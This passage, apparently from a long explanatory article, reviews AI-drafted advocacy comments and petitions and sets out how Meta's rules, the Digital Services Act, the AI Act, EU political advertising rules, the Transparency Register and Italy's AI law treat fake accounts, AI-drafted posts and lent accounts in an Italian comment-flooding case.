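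Beckett, an advocate of safer nicotine products, complains in the opinion article *A story of two consultations* that the Commission then ignored these responses. The Commission's summary covers a separate questionnaire with about 41,700 responses and leaves out the 82,087 that people wrote in their own words or with the tool. Beckett suspects that the Commission disliked the views people expressed. If doubts about AI also contributed, the tool harmed the people who had written without it.

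### Longer petitions without more signatures

An AI-written text can be better than the one it replaces without winning more support. In 2023, the petition site Change.org added a tool that drafts a petition from a short description. People in the United States, Britain and Canada got full access 11 weeks before those in Australia. *Introducing AI to an Online Petition Platform Changed Outputs but not Outcomes* (Corpus, Gilbert and colleagues, 2025) used this delay to measure the tool's effect, drawing on 1.5 million petitions. The study subtracted the change in Australia from the change in the other three countries to cancel out anything that affected all four equally.

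The typical petition grew by about 54 words, or 49%. Petitions also became harder to read and more alike, although independent raters found them better written and more persuasive. The news agency AGI covered the study in October 2026 under the headline that AI makes petitions longer but brings no more signatures, as reproduced in Zazoom's *L'IA allunga le petizioni online ma non porta più firme* (2026).

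Corpus and colleagues measured the share of petitions that got at least ten signatures and the share that got a comment within 30 days. Neither share improved. The share with a comment fell by 2.5 percentage points, which could easily be chance. These thresholds show whether a petition attracts some initial response, so the study can't rule out that AI helps a few petitions become very popular.

Corpus and colleagues suggest three possible reasons. The tool may improve the prose without adding the local knowledge that makes a cause convincing, readers may distrust text that sounds like AI, or people may care less about a petition they didn't write themselves and share it less widely. They cannot tell from their data which of these apply, but the last would matter for comment campaigns too. Someone who spends an evening writing to an MEP may well remember the issue at the next election, but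 the MEP has less reason to expect that of someone who pressed a button.

### The case for and against AI drafting

Many people have views on farm policy but no time to write about them, or struggle to write a formal letter. Companies and trade associations pay professionals to write theirs. AI can narrow that gap, and Kreps and Kriner (2023), in *How AI Threatens Democracy*, accept that help with a letter to an official could strengthen civic engagement. Massimo Andolina, who heads Philip Morris's European region, similarly argued that calling a tool for democratic participation "manipulative" means questioning one side's right to be heard (Eunews, 2026).

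There is little evidence so far that such tools bring in new people. On Change.org, the number of people writing petitions stayed about the same after the site introduced its AI tool. But visitors to that site have usually already decided to write something. A campaign page that approaches people who hadn't planned to write might do better, as the tobacco campaign suggests.

The main argument against AI drafting is that supporters may end up sending someone else's opinion. In *Motie van het lid Synhaeve c.s* (2026), a motion put to the Dutch parliament in June, Synhaeve objected that the tobacco tools turn citizens into a channel for a company's commercial position. Rik Joosen, an expert on EU lobbying at Leiden University, told the Dutch journalists that the tool had got citizens to take part, but not with a genuine voice of their own.

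People who edit an AI-written draft to match their views can still come across differently than they would in their own words. *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026) reports a study in which 1,501 people wrote a paragraph about a political question and then edited an AI-written version until it reflected their view. About 10,000 readers rated both kinds of paragraph without knowing which was which, and the two versions gave them systematically different impressions of the same writers and their opinions.

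AI drafting also hides how many messages share one source. An MEP's office that receives 500 copies of a template letter can see that one campaign has 500 supporters. If a model words each letter differently, the letters appear to come from 500 people who reached the same conclusion independently.

Neither objection applies to a tool that asks supporters what they think, writes only that, and tells the MEP which campaign the message came from. Campaigns have little incentive to build one, because some supporters would ask for amendments the campaign doesn't want. An animal-welfare group that mainly wants to show how many supporters it has could instead send each MEP one letter with 500 names, which the office could read in a minute and check.

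## What politicians demanded and what the rules already say

The League first demanded to know who ran the accounts. Zazoom's *Non posso insultare quel partito* (2026) relayed a headline at 21:23 on 14 November that attributed the same question to Matteo Salvini. In the passages of the video that il Giornale quotes, Carlo Fidanza wants those who blamed the right to be ashamed of themselves, but doesn't ask for an investigation or a new rule.

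Tommaso Foti, the minister for European affairs and a member of Fidanza's party, responded for the government. In an interview with La Stampa, quoted by Conti (2026) in *Cyberattacchi, Foti*, he said that the matter was serious and that some of "our" MEPs had suffered massive attacks. He wanted to know who was behind the bots and who had given the orders. He also said that hacking might not overturn an election result, but that the alarm it causes affects how people vote.

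The interview treats the comments and cyberattacks on schools as the same kind of event. Nothing in the reports suggests that anyone broke into a politician's account, and commenting under a public post doesn't require it. Unlike commenting, unauthorised access to a computer system is a crime in Italy. According to the article's subheading, Prime Minister Giorgia Meloni is seeking a solution with the opposition, but in the quoted answer Foti says only that she had already involved the opposition after an attack on schools a few days earlier.

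The most detailed proposals came three weeks later from the Greens and Left Alliance (AVS), an opposition group. Zazoom's *Elezioni 2027 Avs presenta il piano per la par condicio digitale* (2026), summarising a Fanpage article, reports that on 5 December AVS presented 23 measures on bots, deepfakes and opaque algorithms. *Par condicio* is the Italian name for the rules that give parties equal treatment on television during a campaign, and AVS wants similar rules for the internet before the 2027 election. AVS also criticised the lack of sanctions on political advertising and the delay in applying European rules. The summary doesn't mention the November comments, so they may have had little to do with the plan.

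The same page lists a headline in which Elisabetta Piccolotti, an AVS member of parliament, asks what the government is doing about elections and "cognitive warfare", a term for attempts to influence how a population thinks. Her question is broader than a complaint about comments under a few posts. No published text of a separate demand from Angelo Bonelli, one of AVS's leaders, has turned up.

In July the governing majority and the opposition agreed to keep deepfakes out of political debate, according to il Giornale's *Patto Schlein-Meloni contro l’Ai in campagna elettorale* (2026). The agreement would not have covered these comments, because they were text and a deepfake is a realistic fake image, video or recording.

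No parliamentary question about the comments has come to light, nor has any complaint to AGCOM, Italy's communications regulator. Salvini's request to the police is the closest thing to a formal step, but nobody has published a police complaint, so it is unclear whether he filed one or only made the request in public. Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic do not appear to have commented on the case.

### Three ways to post the same comments

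The legal position depends heavily on how the comments reached the page. Suppose an animal-welfare group wants 300 comments under the posts of MEPs on the agriculture committee. It could get them in three ways:

- **Fake accounts.** Software runs 300 invented profiles and posts from them.
- **Pasted drafts.** The group's AI tool writes a draft for each of 300 supporters, who post it themselves.
- **Lent accounts.** The 300 supporters let the group's software post from their real profiles, and they don't see each comment first.

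A real campaign could also mix these methods, as Domenico Giordano suspected in il Giornale, and different rules would then apply to different accounts.

### Meta's rules

Facebook requires people to use the name they go by in everyday life. Instagram accepts pseudonyms but forbids impersonation. On both platforms, Meta's Community Standards prohibit inauthentic behaviour, which broadly means misleading Meta or its users about who is behind an account or how popular something is. Meta reserves the term "coordinated inauthentic behaviour" for more sophisticated networks that rely on fake accounts. The 300 invented profiles would break these rules even if every comment was polite and accurate.

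Posting a draft is different, because the people are real and may honestly agree with the text. Meta generally allows supporters to organise and repeat a slogan. It can still act if they post very frequently, which counts as spam, or if they use comments to harass someone.

In December 2021 Meta announced that it had removed a network in Italy and France linked to V_V, an anti-vaccination movement. The movement's supporters had used real, duplicate and fake accounts to flood the posts of doctors, journalists and elected officials with comments. Meta called this "brigading" and concluded that they were trying to intimidate people into silence. This precedent probably wouldn't apply to a few hundred requests to sign a pledge, which would be annoying but much milder. It might apply to a mass of insults under Salvini's posts.

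Lending an account breaks Meta's rules more clearly than pasting a draft does. Facebook's terms forbid users from sharing a password or giving someone else access to their account. They also forbid automated access without Meta's permission, even if the account's owner consents. Supporters who thought they were helping animals could lose their accounts.

### The Digital Services Act

The Digital Services Act (DSA) is the EU's main law on online platforms. Its strictest duties apply to services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, including Facebook and Instagram. These platforms must assess at least once a year whether their services create serious risks, including risks to civic debate and elections. The assessment must consider deliberate manipulation of the service, including fake accounts and automated use. If a platform finds a serious risk, it must take reasonable measures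 to reduce it. The European Commission can fine the platform up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover if it doesn't.

These duties fall on Meta, not on whoever posted the comments. The DSA doesn't make a fake account illegal, and one network getting through doesn't prove that Meta broke the law. The Commission would have to show that Meta's assessment or precautions were inadequate in general. A few hundred comments under seven politicians' posts would be weak evidence of that on their own.

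The Commission had already opened formal proceedings against X, Meta and TikTok linked to risks of this kind, its executive vice-president, Henna Virkkunen, told the Greek MEP Sakis Arnaoutoglou on 6 March 2025, in an answer published by the Greek news site kozanimedia.gr. She said a voluntary code on disinformation, which includes commitments against the malicious use of bots, had also become a benchmark for judging whether platforms comply with the DSA. Platforms that sign the code must undergo an independent audit every year.

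Arnaoutoglou had also asked whether compulsory identification of bots would be workable. Virkkunen neither accepted nor rejected the idea, but mentioned EU-funded research, including the vera.ai project, which develops tools to find accounts sharing identical or similar content. Such a tool would probably flag all 300 accounts in each version of the animal-welfare example, so a person would still have to find out which were fake.

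The DSA also protects people whom a platform mistakes for bots. When Meta removes a comment or suspends an account, it must normally give the user a reason and a way to complain, and it must consider freedom of expression when it enforces its terms. These protections matter if Fanpage is right that many of the accounts belong to real users. If a politician persuaded Meta to delete every comment containing the refusal, some constituents might have their comments removed, though losing that particular text would do them little harm.

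Salvini asked who ran the accounts, and authorities may be able to find out under existing rules. A court or another competent authority can order a platform to hand over information about specific users, and the DSA sets out what such an order must contain. The legal basis for the order has to come from another law, such as one that makes the suspected conduct a crime. An Italian prosecutor would probably need something else that the accounts had posted, because a refusal to insult a party is not itself an insult.

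Since late October 2025, researchers at universities and similar organisations have been able to apply through a national regulator (AGCOM in Italy) for non-public platform data, if they need it to study serious risks in the EU. Researchers with an approved project could ask Meta for the comments' posting times and for signs of automation, but the process would take months, and newspapers can't apply on their own.

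### The AI Act

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act covers disclosure. Most of it took effect on 2 August 2026, before the comments appeared. Three of its duties might apply.

The first concerns AI systems that interact directly with people. The company that supplies such a system must make sure users know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. This requirement clearly covers a campaign page with a chatbot that helps supporters write. It might also cover a bot that replies to MEPs, but a program that leaves one comment and never responds is a doubtful case.

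The second is a duty on suppliers to mark AI-generated text, images, audio and video so that software can recognise them. In November 2025 the Commission proposed extra time for systems already on the market before August 2026, and in May 2026 negotiators for the Parliament and the national governments agreed on a deadline of 2 December. On that timetable, an older model did not have to mark its text in mid-November but does now. The marks are also hard to preserve in a short comment, and a supporter who copies the text into Facebook may leave any hidden data behind.

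The third rule requires whoever uses the AI system to disclose that a text is AI-generated if they publish it to inform the public on matters of public interest. EU farm law is surely such a matter. It is less clear that a comment asking an MEP to sign a pledge is meant to inform the public, since its main purpose is to persuade one politician. The rule also exempts text that a person has reviewed and for which someone takes editorial responsibility.

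The group behind the 300 fake accounts would find it hard to use that exception, because nobody reads the comments or takes responsibility for them. The same is true of lent accounts if the software posts without showing the owners the text. Supporters who read a draft before posting it have a stronger claim to the exception, and Article 50 probably doesn't apply to them anyway, because the Act excludes people who use AI for personal, non-professional purposes. Whether the group must disclose anything in that case depends on whether it or the supporter counts as the publisher.

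A breach can bring a fine of up to €15 million or, for a company, 3% of worldwide annual turnover if that is higher. These duties would have mattered more if the model had written the comments as requested, because the refusals accidentally revealed that they came from an AI.

### The regulation on political advertising

The EU's regulation on political advertising has applied in full since 10 October 2025. A message can count as political advertising if it is "liable and designed to influence" voting behaviour or a legislative process at any level, from a town council to the EU. A request to back amendments to the CMO proposal is an attempt to influence a legislative process.

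The message must also be one that someone normally provides for payment, through in-house activities, or as part of a political advertising campaign. Political opinions that people express in a personal capacity are exempt. A retired teacher's comment asking an MEP to support better conditions for hens is an opinion, and it probably remains one if the teacher found the words on a campaign page.

A comment from a fake account can't be a personal opinion, because the person it claims to come from doesn't exist. If the group paid a company to run the accounts, the company would be providing an advertising service and would have to record who paid and how much. The published message would need a label naming the sponsor and the law the message aimed to influence. An operator selling insults about the League to a political client would have similar duties. If the group ran the accounts itself,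 the message could still count as advertising, but many of the duties apply only to businesses paid to provide a service.

Lent accounts are the hardest to classify. The owners have agreed to the campaign's aims, so the comments may reflect what they think. But they didn't choose the words or decide when to post, which makes "personal capacity" a strained description. If the owners were paid, that description would be much harder to defend.

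The regulation may also make comments more attractive to campaigners. Meta stopped selling political and social-issue advertisements in the EU in October 2025, blaming the new requirements, but a group campaigning on farm law can still ask its supporters to comment on Facebook.

Enforcement depends on the member states, which set sanctions within the regulation's limits. The maximum fine is 6% of a sponsor's or service provider's annual income, budget or turnover. Zazoom reports that AVS complained about missing sanctions. If Italy has no penalty in place, its authorities could find that a paid network broke the regulation and still be unable to fine it.

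### The EU Transparency Register

The Transparency Register is a public list of organisations that try to influence the EU institutions. Registered organisations disclose their goals, clients and spending on lobbying. The agreement behind the register covers meetings and indirect methods, including communication campaigns and "grassroots initiatives", so a page that helps supporters write to MEPs is covered. People who write on their own behalf don't have to register.

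An organisation has to join the register only if it wants to do certain things, such as get a long-term pass to the Parliament's buildings or speak at a public hearing. Commenting on Facebook is not one of them, so a group that never seeks a meeting could run the whole campaign without registering.

The code of conduct matters more for a group that has registered. It requires lobbyists to identify themselves and the interests they represent, and not to seek decisions dishonestly. Inventing three hundred citizens would breach the code. Pasted drafts would be much easier to defend, particularly if the group ran its campaign page under its own name. Lent accounts fall somewhere in between, because the supporters exist but an MEP would wrongly assume they had written the comments.

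Anyone can complain to the register's secretariat, which can remove an organisation and bar it for up to two years. Fidanza could complain without help from the police or Meta, but would first need the organisation's name and some evidence. A complaint wouldn't help Salvini, because the register covers lobbying of the EU institutions, not insults aimed at an Italian party.

### Italy's AI law

Law 132 of 2025, Italy's first general law on AI, took effect on 10 October 2025. One of its principles is that the use of AI must not expose democratic debate to unlawful interference. The principle seems to apply here, but it carries no penalty of its own and does not define what makes interference unlawful.

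The law's new crime of spreading deepfakes carries one to five years in prison. It applies to falsified images, videos and voices that mislead people and cause unjust harm, so it does not cover AI-written comments.

Italian criminal law already punished anyone who used violence, threats or deception to stop a person exercising a political right, or to make them exercise it against their will. The AI law also raises the penalty to between two and six years in prison when the deception uses AI. A prosecutor might argue that someone used 300 invented constituents to deceive an MEP into backing an amendment. The case would be difficult because the MEP remains free to vote either way, and politicians often misjudge public opinion without anyone committing a crime.

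The law also allows a heavier sentence for other offences when the use of AI made them more insidious or harder to resist. The offence most likely to apply here is impersonation, which Italian law defines as deceiving people by using a false name or posing as someone else to gain an advantage or cause harm. Courts have applied it to false social media profiles, so a fake account with a stolen photo could qualify. People who post a draft under their own names or willingly lend their accounts are not impersonating anyone.

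### How the rules compare

The table applies the rules to the 300 comments about farm law. For the DSA, it shows what Meta must do, since the people posting have no duties under that part of the law.

| Rule | Fake accounts run by software | Real people posting an AI draft | Real accounts posting automatically with consent | The answer depends mainly on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's rules | Forbidden | Allowed, unless it becomes spam or harassment | Forbidden without Meta's permission | Deception and automation |
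| Digital Services Act | Meta must assess and reduce the risk if it is serious | Meta must also protect free expression | Meta must assess automated use | Scale and Meta's precautions |
| AI Act, Article 50 | Disclosure probably required if the text is meant to inform the public | No duty on private supporters; the tool's supplier has duties | Disclosure may be required, since nobody reviews the text | Disclosure and human review |
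| Political advertising regulation | Applies to a paid network; less certain for an unpaid one | Probably exempt as personal opinion, unless someone pays | Uncertain, but likely to apply if someone pays | Payment |
| Transparency Register | Breaches the code if the group has registered | Covers the campaign, not the supporters | Covers the campaign; hiding its role could breach the code | Registration and disclosure |
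| Italy's AI law | Possible heavier sentence for impersonation | Probably no offence | Probably no offence | Deception |

The insult comments have no obvious connection with EU legislation, so the Transparency Register would not cover them. The political advertising regulation would apply only if they served a political actor or were meant to influence voters. Defamation law could apply to an insult that someone actually posted, whether a person or a model wrote it.

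Payment could also change the position of people who lend their accounts. If the group paid each owner €20 for a week's access, the owners would be selling something very close to advertising space, and the claim that the comments were personal opinions would look weak. None of the reports suggests that anyone paid the real users whose accounts were used to post the Italian comments.
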